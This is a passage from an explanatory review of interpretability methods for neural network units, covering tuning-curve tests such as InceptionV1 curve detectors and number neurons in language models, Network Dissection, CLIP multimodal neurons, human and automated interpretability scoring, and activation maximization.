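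The output layer shows how misleading a good fit can be, because we know what its units were trained to detect. The unit for ping-pong balls is among the ten most V4-like units in that layer. The curvature model fits its responses to the shapes with a correlation of 0.72, and its preferences hardly change with position. A round outline is only one property of a ping-pong ball, but someone who had tested the unit only with white silhouettes would have had good reason to call it a detector of rounded outlines. The shapes had no texture, colour or background, so the fit could measure only how well curvature explained differences in the unit's responses to outlines, not how much curvature contributes to its response to a photograph.

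Photographs alone don't show whether unit 156 responds to paws or to edges. ImageNet has many categories of dog, so even a unit that responds to any light, rounded lower edge will have many of its strongest responses on pictures of dogs. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes units that often respond at the boundaries of objects, but they respond anywhere fine detail meets a smooth area, so they aren't boundary detectors. To test unit 156, a researcher could put fur inside other outlines and other textures inside the outline of a paw.

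With an artificial network, researchers can run that experiment immediately on the same unit, which is the best reply to the objection that controlled stimuli are too narrow. Pospisil and colleagues also apply the argument in reverse, asking whether V4 neurons that seem to encode curvature are also selective for textures or colours of objects that matter to the monkey. Answering this would take longer recording sessions with richer stimuli. Even then, someone has to think of the right property to vary, and here the idea of fur came from the photographs.

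### Drawn curves in InceptionV1

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tested ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1 with both drawings and photographs. Each unit seemed to respond to curves at a different orientation. For the drawings, they varied the orientation and radius of artificial curves together, which turns the tuning curve into a two-dimensional map.

The drawings activated the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. Measuring in standard deviations lets us compare these responses with those to photographs, which dividing by the maximum would not. The units were selective for orientation but tolerated a wide range of radii, and filling in the shapes or changing their colour made little difference. Tightly curved arcs activated a unit over a wider range of rotations than flat ones, because a tight arc contains more orientations,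 up to a complete circle, which contains all of them.

A unit might respond to any shape that points in the right direction, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew angles made of two straight lines. The angles produced weaker responses than curves did, and the response was strongest when the angle most resembled the preferred curve. Activation rose as they gradually rounded off the corner. Together with the tests of colour and filling, these results make a much better case for curve detection than a single orientation tuning curve would.

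The ten tuning curves are roughly bell-shaped, and as one falls the next rises, so together they cover most orientations. Units that respond to two different orientations help fill the two large gaps that remain. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1 (2024)* applied the same test to features from a sparse autoencoder and found curve detectors for orientations between those of the original units.

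In the experiment, barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could also shift the activation by several standard deviations. A tuning curve measured in steps of ten degrees would hide this variation, since it can look smooth even if the unit's response is jagged between steps.

Cammarata labelled more than 800 photographs by hand for unit 3b:379 without seeing the activations. The unit was active in only 11 percent of cases, usually weakly. Strong activations were rare but nearly always went with curves. Weighting activations by size and frequency, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the unit's total activation. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and a closer look did find subtle curves in many of the photographs labelled as having none. Still, nearly half the activation of this very thoroughly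 tested unit came from images in which Cammarata had seen no suitable curve.

In the next layer, unit 4a:406 looked like a detector of upward curves, but it also responded at two other angles. These extra peaks in its tuning curve were a warning, because a simple curve detector should not have them. Photographs showed that the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The AlexNet units with good fits had no such warning signs. Cammarata and colleagues also tested the interpretation of the curve detectors in a different way, by building a replacement for them by hand.

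### Number neurons in language models

Language has fewer properties than images do that an experimenter can vary in small steps. Rotating a line by one degree barely changes an image, but replacing a word changes the meaning, the word's frequency and its usual neighbours all at once. Numbers are one exception, because they have an order and different numbers can fill the same place in a sentence.

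A language model receives "19" and "20" as different tokens, and nothing in the tokens themselves shows that the numbers are neighbours. A smooth tuning curve over numbers is therefore stronger evidence of learning than a smooth curve over line angles in a vision model. Two lines at neighbouring angles share most of their pixels, so even an untrained unit may respond to them similarly. If a language model's neuron responds similarly to neighbouring numbers, the model must have learned something that relates them.

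In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured number tuning in 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the sentence "The number is *n*" for every *n* from 1 to 40 and recorded the activations of MLP neurons at the number. In every model, at least one neuron tracked the number, with a correlation between 0.68 and 0.98 on numbers not used to select the neuron.

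Testing on separate numbers is essential with so many neurons to choose from. Even if the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B gave independent random activations to the 40 sentences, the best one would typically reach a correlation of about 0.67 with the number.

The shape of the curves depended on how Wu and colleagues selected the neurons. At first they ranked neurons by their linear correlation with *n*, and the activation of every neuron they found rose or fell steadily with *n*. This ranking was bound to miss neurons with a symmetrical peak midway between 1 and 40, because their linear correlation is exactly zero, however precise their tuning. They then selected the 30 neurons in each model that a quadratic curve fitted best, and counted a neuron as bell-shaped if the quadratic fitted clearly better than a straight line and peaked well inside the range. Bell-shaped neurons appeared in many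 of these lists of 30, and a wider search found them in every model.

To check whether these neurons responded to quantity or to particular digits, Wu and colleagues spelled out the numbers and measured the same neurons again.

| Model family | Models tested | Bell-shaped among the best 30 | Correlation between digit and word curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 17–43% | 0.64–0.69 |
| Phi | 2 | 13–27% | 0.59–0.68 |
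| Mistral | 2 | 17–40% | 0.60–0.70 |
| Gemma | 2 | 0–23% | 0.51–0.69 |
| Qwen | 7 | 0–10% | 0.01–0.64 |

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B peaked near 18 in both formats, and its two curves had a correlation of 0.96. The average correlations are less impressive, because randomly chosen neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models reached 0.30 to 0.51. Many of the neurons with bell-shaped curves seem to respond partly to quantity, but the format also affects their responses, and the evidence is weak in most Qwen models.

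The second selection rule has its own bias. A quadratic has one broad hump, so it fits poorly if a neuron responds only to 7, or to every number that ends in 7. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, re-examined 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with periodic tuning along the number line, which Feucht and colleagues had linked to addition. They plotted the activations against both numbers being added, since a curve for one number alone could miss how the neuron responds to the pair.

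An orderly response to a quantity doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, presented numbers, durations and distances to two chat models, averaging over five carrier sentences for each value, and analyzed whole layers rather than single neurons. In all three domains, the distance between activations grew with the ratio of two quantities more than with their difference, so 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200. Yet both models performed at chance when judging which of two durations or distances was greater.

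### Position in a line of text

The number sentences are short and artificial, like AlexNet's white silhouettes. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used ordinary prose and controlled each word's position in its line. Much text on the internet has a fixed line width, and to predict the line breaks, a model has to compute whether the next word fits. The researchers removed the line breaks from varied prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so the same words appeared at different positions. They grouped tokens by the number of characters since the last line break and averaged the activations in each group to even out the influence of the words themselves.

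Gurnee and colleagues found ten features with smooth tuning curves for this count in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features are learned combinations rather than individual neurons, and came from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. One responded when the count was between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and at most positions two were active at once. The curves were wider at higher counts, as tuning curves for number often are in biological neurons. They compare the features to InceptionV1's curve detectors and to place cells, biological neurons that respond when an animal is in a certain location. They also changed the count recorded inside the model, which changed whether it predicted a line break.

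Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same tuning in Gemma 3 4B, an open model, using features from a network trained to imitate an MLP layer. Of eight features with a clean peak at some position in the line, seven had nearly the same tuning curve as a single neuron of the model, so at least some of this tuning is visible in individual neurons. But in one pair, the feature and the neuron had quite different weights despite their similar curves. Two units can therefore respond alike to a controlled property without computing it from the same inputs. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal (2026)* also reports an orderly representation of character count in Llama-3.1-8B, so the finding is not limited to one company's models.

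Most properties of text can't be varied in equal steps the way line width can. The nearest equivalent is to compare many pairs of sentences that differ in only one property, such as whether the sentence is sarcastic or whether its subject is singular or plural. This shows whether a neuron distinguishes the two cases, but it gives only two points, compared with 150 on the curve from the line-width experiment.

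## Naming what a unit responds to from natural images

Drawn curves and number sentences test for a property that the researcher already had in mind. Researchers can name thousands of units without a separate hypothesis for each by presenting photographs whose contents people have already labelled, and searching for the label that best matches each unit's responses. The name depends on the list of labels as well as on the unit.

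### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this search in convolutional networks. It merged several annotated image collections into one called Broden, whose labels cover scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark exact regions of an image, and one pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

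The method treats a whole feature map as one unit. A program records the unit's activation map for every image in Broden and finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in all images. The map is much coarser than the photograph (13 × 13 in AlexNet's last convolutional layer), so the program enlarges it to the photograph's size by interpolation. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold form a mask *M*, which the program compares with the region *L* that has a given label. The score is the intersection over union,

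IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|,

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over all images with labels of that category. It is 1 if the two regions coincide in every image and 0 if they never overlap. The program repeats this for 1,197 concepts and gives the unit the one with the highest score, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

Suppose that the images contain 100 million pixels in all, so that a unit's mask covers 500,000 of them. An invented unit might give these results:

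| Concept | Labelled pixels | Overlap with the mask | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 300,000 | 100,000 | 700,000 | 0.143 |
| Chandelier | 30,000 | 25,000 | 505,000 | 0.050 |
| Ceiling | 8,000,000 | 200,000 | 8,300,000 | 0.024 |

The unit's label is "lamp". Ceilings fill twice as much of the mask as lamps do, but the unit stays below its threshold on nearly all ceiling pixels. Chandeliers activate it reliably but make up only a twentieth of the mask.

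If Broden had no label for lamps, the same unit would be labeled a chandelier detector, which sounds plausible but is too narrow. If Broden also lacked "chandelier", the unit's best score would be 0.024, and it would count as uninterpretable even though the unit itself was the same. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks.

The cutoff of 0.04 is also low. If a concept covers as many pixels as the mask, an overlap of 8 percent of the mask is enough to pass. Yet the cutoff can exclude very common concepts. In the example, a concept that covers more than 12.5 million pixels can never pass, because the mask is less than a twenty-fifth of its size. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of named units but not the ranking of the networks, so the method is more reliable for comparing networks than for naming a particular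 unit.

Human raters also checked Network Dissection's labels. They saw the 15 image patches that most strongly activated a unit of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The comparison included only units whose human-written label raters had already accepted. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 percent of Network Dissection's labels for these units, and a second group accepted 91 percent of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 82 percent of the human labels but only 37 percent of Network Dissection's, because Broden has few words for simple patterns. Sometimes both labels fit the same patches, as when Network Dissection labelled a unit "crosswalk" and a person wrote "horizontal lines".

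Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are special by replacing the 256 units of the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. They made the mixtures with a rotation that later layers could undo, so no information was lost. Network Dissection then found 80 percent fewer distinct concepts. But in BERT, random mixtures had looked as readable as single coordinates. Network Dissection's test is stricter, because a concept has to match the unit's mask across the whole dataset and not just in ten top examples. The networks also differ, so we can't tell from these two experiments which difference explains the conflicting results.

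Later versions reduce the labelling work. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes one in which a separate image-segmentation model outlines the concepts. This version can still name units only with concepts that the segmentation model can identify.

### Units that respond to photographs, drawings and words

Outlined regions can mark an object such as a lamp more easily than an idea. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes units in CLIP that respond to a person or theme in several visual forms. CLIP is an OpenAI system that learned to match images from the internet with their captions. Unit 244 in the second-to-last layer of one version responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to an image of the word "spider". By comparison, a person detector in InceptionV1 responds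 to photographed faces but hardly to drawn faces or text.

Goh and colleagues drew on recordings from 2005 in which a neuron in a patient's brain responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. To look for similar units in CLIP, they examined the photographs that most activated each unit, images generated to activate it, and pictures of English words.

The researchers tested a unit for Donald Trump more thoroughly. They collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand into categories to estimate how likely each category was at a given activation. When the activation was above 30 standard deviations, more than 90 percent of the images related to Trump. They then chose particular people, searched the internet for photographs of them speaking at a microphone, and recorded the unit's response to each person. Trump's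 associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon also activated the unit, but less than Trump did.

Among the labelled images, pictures related to black and gay rights also consistently produced strong negative activations. Only four of the 650 images fit this description, so Goh and colleagues tested the first ten image search results for each topic, without looking at their activations beforehand. These images produced activations of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations.

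Because units can respond to written words, adding text to an image should be able to mislead the model. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the work, describes a finance unit that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Adding text that activates this unit can make CLIP classify a picture of a dog as a piggy bank. This confirms that text and objects can have the same effect on CLIP's answer, but it doesn't isolate the finance unit's contribution, because the text may also affect many other units.

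Such units don't cover everything CLIP can recognise. It represents most of the people it can recognise by combinations of units, not by a dedicated unit for each. OpenAI also reports that CLIP can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found neither a San Francisco unit nor a simple combination of units, such as "California" and "city".

Feucht doubts the comparison with the brain. CLIP has to map images to the meaning of their captions to succeed in training, so abstract features are less surprising there. Finding some of them in single units is still surprising. The Halle Berry recordings are also contentious, and Gabriel Kreiman, who helped make them, has since questioned that line of work.

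### Testing whether people can predict a unit's response

Goh and colleagues sampled 50 units and classified 76 percent as interpretable, 18 percent as responding to several separate things and 6 percent as not yet interpretable. But they were judging their own work, and someone who has studied hundreds of images may see a theme that nobody else would. A more objective approach is to ask people who know nothing about a unit to predict its responses.

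Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether paid online participants could use example images to predict which new image would activate a unit more. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. Two new photographs appeared between the two sets, and the participant had to choose the one that activated the unit more. Guessing would give 50 percent correct. Participants didn't have to describe what the unit responds to, so they could choose correctly by using a pattern they couldn't name.

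The experiment covered 767 randomly chosen units in nine models, with 30 participants for each unit. It produced more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They included pairs with the same design, one trained on about a million images and the other on 400 million.

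Zimmermann and colleagues found that larger models were no easier to read than smaller ones, even though having more units should reduce the need for one unit to serve several purposes. With natural images, participants were right about 80 percent of the time for every model. They did no better on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet, and somewhat worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, which has the same general design as a language model. Synthetic images helped participants less than natural ones in all the models tested with both.

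The 80 percent figure comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs, taking the strongly activating one from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Performance dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile. The units that were easiest to predict in the first test did not reliably remain the easiest in the harder ones. The activations tapered off smoothly with no separate group at the top, so there was no obvious sign that the harder photographs produced a different kind of response.

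Even in the easy version, participants can choose correctly without much understanding of the unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reproduces a trial that people can solve by elimination. They can tell from the weakly activating images that the unit is not a corn detector, which is enough to choose correctly, even though it is hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common. The paper's control experiment replaces the nine strongly activating images with uninformative ones. If the test measured only understanding of the unit, participants would then be right 50 percent of the time.

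### Scoring 70 million units

Testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaces the human participants with DreamSim, a network trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

The calculation follows the human task. Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity between a new photograph *q* and a set of example images *E*, and let *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating examples. For each photograph, the program calculates

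Δ(*q*) = *s*(*q*, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*, *E*⁻),

which is positive if the photograph looks more like the strong examples. The probability of choosing correctly between the strong photograph *q*⁺ and the weak one *q*⁻ is

*p* = σ(α[Δ(*q*⁺) − Δ(*q*⁻)]),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α scales the differences so that the results match human scores. If *q*⁺ has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two sets, and *q*⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4, the difference in brackets is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, so *p* is above one half. The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such pairs.

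The score's correlation with the human results was 0.98 across models and 0.80 across single units, close to the limit of 0.82 that Zimmermann and colleagues estimated from the noise in the human data. They also used the score to predict which untested units people would find easier or harder. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units that people had not yet tested, then ran the human experiment with 236 participants. People did better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and worse on the low-scoring ones.

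They could then score more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The models' average scores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5 between ImageNet accuracy and average score. The nine-model experiment had found no such relation for natural images, but it compared far fewer models.

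A correlation of −0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models, and models that differ in accuracy also differ in design and training data. Following a single model through training removes some of these differences. In a ResNet-50, the average score rose to around 0.93 during the first pass through the training images, then declined while accuracy kept improving. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, the units late in training may be just as orderly as the early ones but harder for people to recognise from a handful of pictures.

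Much of the difference between models came from their lowest-scoring units. The highest scores were similar across models, but some models had a separate group of units that scored only slightly above 0.5. Wider layers tended to score higher. This would make sense if features have to share units when there are too few, but width may also correlate with other properties of a layer, such as its depth.

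The score measures whether strongly activating images resemble one another more than they resemble weakly activating ones, but it doesn't produce a name. Units in the untrained ResNet-50 also scored above chance, apparently because many responded to colour. The score could be too low for a unit like the Spider-Man one if DreamSim doesn't rate a spider and the word "spider" as similar. A single number is also not enough to tell why a unit scores badly. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) separately measures how clear the common theme of a set of examples is and whether the set contains several distinct themes, and compares both measures with people's judgments.

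### Stricter tests of the labels

A unit may be easy to predict and still have the wrong label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how this happens with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a unit responds only to the dogs and the cat. "Animal" fits as well as "pet" if raters look only at the pictures that activate the unit, and "dog" fits as well as "pet" if they check only whether pictures of the named thing activate it. Intersection over union scores "pet" at 1, "dog" at 0.67 and "animal" at 0.5.

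They turned this into two tests for 18 measures that score labels. One test randomly removes half of the images that count as examples of the concept, and the other adds an equal number of wrong ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed, including correlation and intersection over union. Network Dissection chose its labels by intersection over union, so its measure passes, but its human check does not, because raters saw only the strongest patches. The two-choice test of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel resembles another measure that fails, though it asked people to predict activations, not judge labels.

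*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used human raters to estimate how well each label correlates with a unit's activations across all images. Rating every image would have cost about $600 per label, so the study concentrated on the most informative images and corrected the estimate for this selection. It compared five labelling methods on 100 random units in each of two ImageNet models, for a total of $720 instead of an estimated $108,000.

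The best method, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of only 0.19. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match a unit's images with words, reached 0.16. The other three methods, including two that use language models to write labels, reached about 0.12. Raters made mistakes in roughly 13 percent of their judgments, which lowers these figures. But when a vision-language model judged the images instead, the best single-concept labels reached only 0.24 in one model and 0.30 in the other. Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations did best because it is the only one of the five methods designed to fit the full range of activations, including weak ones.

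Network Dissection didn't qualify for the human comparison. In the automated round its labels had a correlation of 0.12 with the units of ResNet-50, half that of the best method. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this largely to concepts missing from Broden, such as many of the animal species that late units in ImageNet models distinguish. Network Dissection might do better on earlier layers or on models trained to recognise scenes. Describing a unit by a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat, raised the correlation to as much as 0.35, but made the label harder to understand.

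Other recent methods test a label by generating new pictures of it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) groups a unit's top images, finds labels for each group, and has an image generator draw each label. For one unit in a ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" activated the unit in 98 percent of the generated pictures and "small round beards" in only 26 percent, although both labels came from the unit's strongest images. On ResNet-50, the method's labels activated the units 86 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for CLIP-Dissect and 45 percent for Network Dissection. Part of this lead arises because the method discards labels that fail the same kind of test. Testing with generated pictures also favours labels that are too narrow. For example, if a unit responds to all cats, the label "black cat" will pass because pictures of black cats activate the unit every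 time.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) names features without example images. It activates a sparse autoencoder feature while a vision-language model processes a blank white image, and the model's language component then describes the image. This removes the bias of a particular image collection, but the description captures the feature's effect on the model, which may not match the inputs that activate the feature.

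*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) can find labels outside a fixed list. A language model proposes a label for a unit, then the method generates five pictures of that concept and measures the unit's average response. This repeats for ten rounds, with the language model using the results to try to propose a better label. One unit's label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the concepts *LINE* found were missing from the predefined lists.

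In ResNet-50, an image generated from LINE's label for a unit activated that unit more than a control image did in about 97 percent of comparisons. Across ordinary images, however, the correlation between a unit's activation and how well the image matched the label, as scored by another model, was only 0.08. The labels therefore describe something that reliably activates the unit, but they predict very little of how its response varies across photographs.

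## Generating images that drive a unit as strongly as possible

*LINE* can only generate images of concepts that a language model proposes. Activation maximization needs neither a name for the concept nor a collection of photographs, and usually starts from random noise. Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) described the version that most later tests examine.

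### Climbing the gradient

The optimizer looks for the image

*x*\* = argmaxₓ [*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)],

where *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation for the image *x*. The regularizer *R*(*x*) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much it counts. Training changes a network's weights while the images stay fixed. As *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains, activation maximization does the reverse, changing the image while the weights stay fixed. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the gradient, a list of how much the activation would change with each pixel value. The optimizer then takes a small step uphill:

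*x* ← *x* + η∇[*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)],

where η is the step size.

The simplest case is a linear unit, *a*(*x*) = *w*·*x*, with the penalty *R*(*x*) = ½|*x*|². The gradient of *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) is *w* − λ*x*, so gradient ascent converges to *x* = *w*/λ, which is the unit's weights displayed as an image. Without the penalty, the contrast would grow without limit. For a deep unit, the gradient of *a* changes with the image, and different starting noise can lead to different maxima.

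Olah and colleagues optimized images for 2,560 steps on InceptionV1. At each step, they padded the image, shifted it at random by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. The network processed the result, and the optimizer updated the image. They usually maximized a whole feature map rather than a unit at one position. For output units, they maximized the class's score rather than the probability computed from the scores, because the probability can also rise when the other classes' scores fall.

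### Why the result looks like noise

Without a regularizer or random transformations, the optimizer produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but looks meaningless to people. This noise seems closely related to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use activation maximization to generate adversarial examples on purpose.

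The number of pixels is part of the explanation. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each value ranges from 0 to 1 and affects the activation with an average slope of 0.01. If the optimizer shifts every value by 0.01 in the favourable direction, the activation rises by about 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15, although no pixel has changed visibly. The changes look like noise because the favourable directions of neighbouring pixels can differ. Olah and colleagues also point to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They add that nobody fully understands the effect.

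Smoothness penalties target the noise directly. Total variation, for example, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

*R*(*x*) = Σ (|*x*ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − *x*ᵢ,ⱼ| + |*x*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ,ⱼ|).

This also suppresses real edges, which is a drawback when many units detect edges. Randomly shifting and rotating the image mainly builds up patterns that survive small movements, because a pattern that depends on an exact alignment of pixels may raise the activation at one step and fail to at the next.

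Olah and colleagues also optimized the image as a sum of waves instead of as pixels, and rescaled the waves so that fine detail did not dominate. A later method, MACO, holds the strength of each wave constant and optimizes only the phases, which determine where the waves line up. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to keep generated images close to natural ones.

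Every regularizer adds an assumption about what images look like. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that the optimization amounts to searching for the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)). The regularizer's factor, exp(−λ*R*(*x*)), acts as a prior, which describes how likely images are before the unit's activation is taken into account. If the prior favours smooth images, a smooth result is not evidence that the unit responds more strongly to them.

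The most probable image can also be very different from a typical one. If an image's 150,528 values varied independently around mid-grey in a bell-shaped distribution, the most probable image would be uniform grey, but almost every image drawn from the distribution would be about 388 standard deviations away from it. This is because the typical distance, in standard deviations, is the square root of the number of values.

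### Learned image generators

A network trained to generate realistic images provides a stronger prior when the optimizer searches only among the images this generator can produce. This gives the most photorealistic results, but makes it hard to tell which parts of a picture come from the unit and which from the generator.

Simpler regularizers work less well on newer networks. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that these regularizers often gave repetitive patterns that were hard to recognise. When MACO generated images for the output classes of a ResNet-50, the network assigned only 29 percent of them to the intended class. *VITAL* adjusts the image until activations in several layers have the same distribution as for real reference images, rather than maximizing the activation, and the network assigned 99.9 percent of the resulting images to the intended class. CLIP, which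 was not used in the optimization, recognised 67 percent of them, compared with 13 percent for MACO and 69 percent for real photographs. *VITAL* also did better in a study with 58 participants.

For a hidden unit, the reference images are the patches that activate it most. *VITAL* weights the activations by their estimated relevance to the unit. This should reduce the influence of irrelevant backgrounds, but the result still depends on a dataset.

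Zhou and colleagues used a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, they nudged the image towards a higher activation of the chosen feature. The aim is to sample typical images that activate the feature, rather than find a single image that maximizes activation. For 100 features from the vision model DINOv3, four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of images showed a common concept. The average rating was 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO images that activated the features about as strongly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may hide unnatural patterns that influence the model.

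*DEXTER* (2025) optimizes a text prompt so that the images a diffusion model generates from it activate chosen units. A prompt is easy to read, but many visual features are hard to put into words. A related method that optimizes prompts scored only 1.95 in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

Researchers can also apply activation maximization to an image generator's own features. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, optimizing the compressed image the model works on. Starting from noise gave only more noise, so they first amplified the feature while the model generated a picture, then used that picture as the starting point. Features from a sparse autoencoder gave clearer images than the layer's raw channels, one of which produced a mixture of eyes, paws and feathers.

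For one feature, the generated images showed coloured strokes from the top left to the bottom right. The dataset images that activated it were composed along the same diagonal but had no object or texture in common, so the shared diagonal would be hard to notice without the generated images. Amplifying the feature had already produced a duller pattern of strokes, so the starting picture may have contributed to the result. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the images by eye and did not test them on other people.

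### Searching without gradients

In *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, Tsai and Cox (2015) wanted to map a unit's "tuning landscape", meaning its response to every possible stimulus. They treated artificial units as black boxes and used only their responses, so that the same procedure could work for biological neurons, where physiologists can't compute gradients.

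The search algorithm, CMA-ES, draws a batch of images from a Gaussian distribution and measures the unit's response to each. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the images that drove the unit most strongly, stretches the distribution in directions that look promising, and draws again. All images have the same total energy, so the algorithm can't raise the response just by increasing contrast.

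Tsai and Cox allowed 100 presentations per pixel, which came to 12,100 for the 11 × 11 images they showed to units in shallow networks and 44,100 for the 21 × 21 images they showed to units in deeper ones. At one image per second, the searches would take about 3.4 and 12 hours. Even the longest of Hubel and Wiesel's recordings would have had time for only the smaller search. A 224 × 224 colour image, with three values per pixel, would need 15 million presentations. With gradients, Olah and colleagues needed only 2,560 steps, because each backward pass computes at once how the unit's response changes with each pixel.

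Tsai and Cox also studied how a unit's response changes away from its best image. At each of five angular distances from that image, they searched for the images with the highest and lowest responses. The high-response images show which changes the unit tolerates, and the low-response images show which changes it is most sensitive to. For a linear unit, both the highest and lowest responses follow the cosine of the angle. Units in networks with one level of processing tolerated some changes well, but their lowest responses fell no faster than the cosine. Units in networks with two levels were both more tolerant and more selective.

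The networks Tsai and Cox tested had random weights, apart from a trained classifier on top. The units still responded most strongly to structured, textured images, so a structured image is not evidence that a unit has learned anything. Tsai and Cox also proposed using the procedure on biological neurons but did not try it. Other groups had shown optimized images to monkeys by 2019.

### Do generated images separate cause from correlation?

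The main argument for generating images instead of collecting them is that optimization, as Olah and colleagues put it, separates the causes of a response from things that merely correlate with them. A photograph of a cow may include grass that has no effect on the unit, but grass should appear in an image optimized from noise only if adding it raised the unit's activation.

The optimizer raises the unit's response minus a regularization penalty, *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*). When the regularization is weak, nearly everything in the image is there because it raised the response, but people can't interpret the image. Stronger regularization makes it easier to interpret, but a generator trained on images where cows usually stand on grass may add grass around a cow even if the grass doesn't raise the response. Olah and colleagues describe this as a spectrum, with adversarial examples at one end and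 dataset examples at the other.

A single image may also show only one of several things that activate a unit. For one unit in InceptionV1, the optimizer produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, but they shared a fur-like texture. The dataset examples supported the idea that the unit responds to this texture, and one showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Rewarding differences can also introduce unrelated details, including eyes.

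In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether images generated to drive a unit strongly help people predict its responses. They ran a two-choice test on feature maps of InceptionV1, which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later applied to nine models. Participants were right 92 percent of the time with natural examples and 82 percent with synthetic ones. With natural examples, they were also more confident, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. The first experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 confirmed the advantage. With a single example, accuracy was 73 percent for natural images and 65 percent for synthetic ones.

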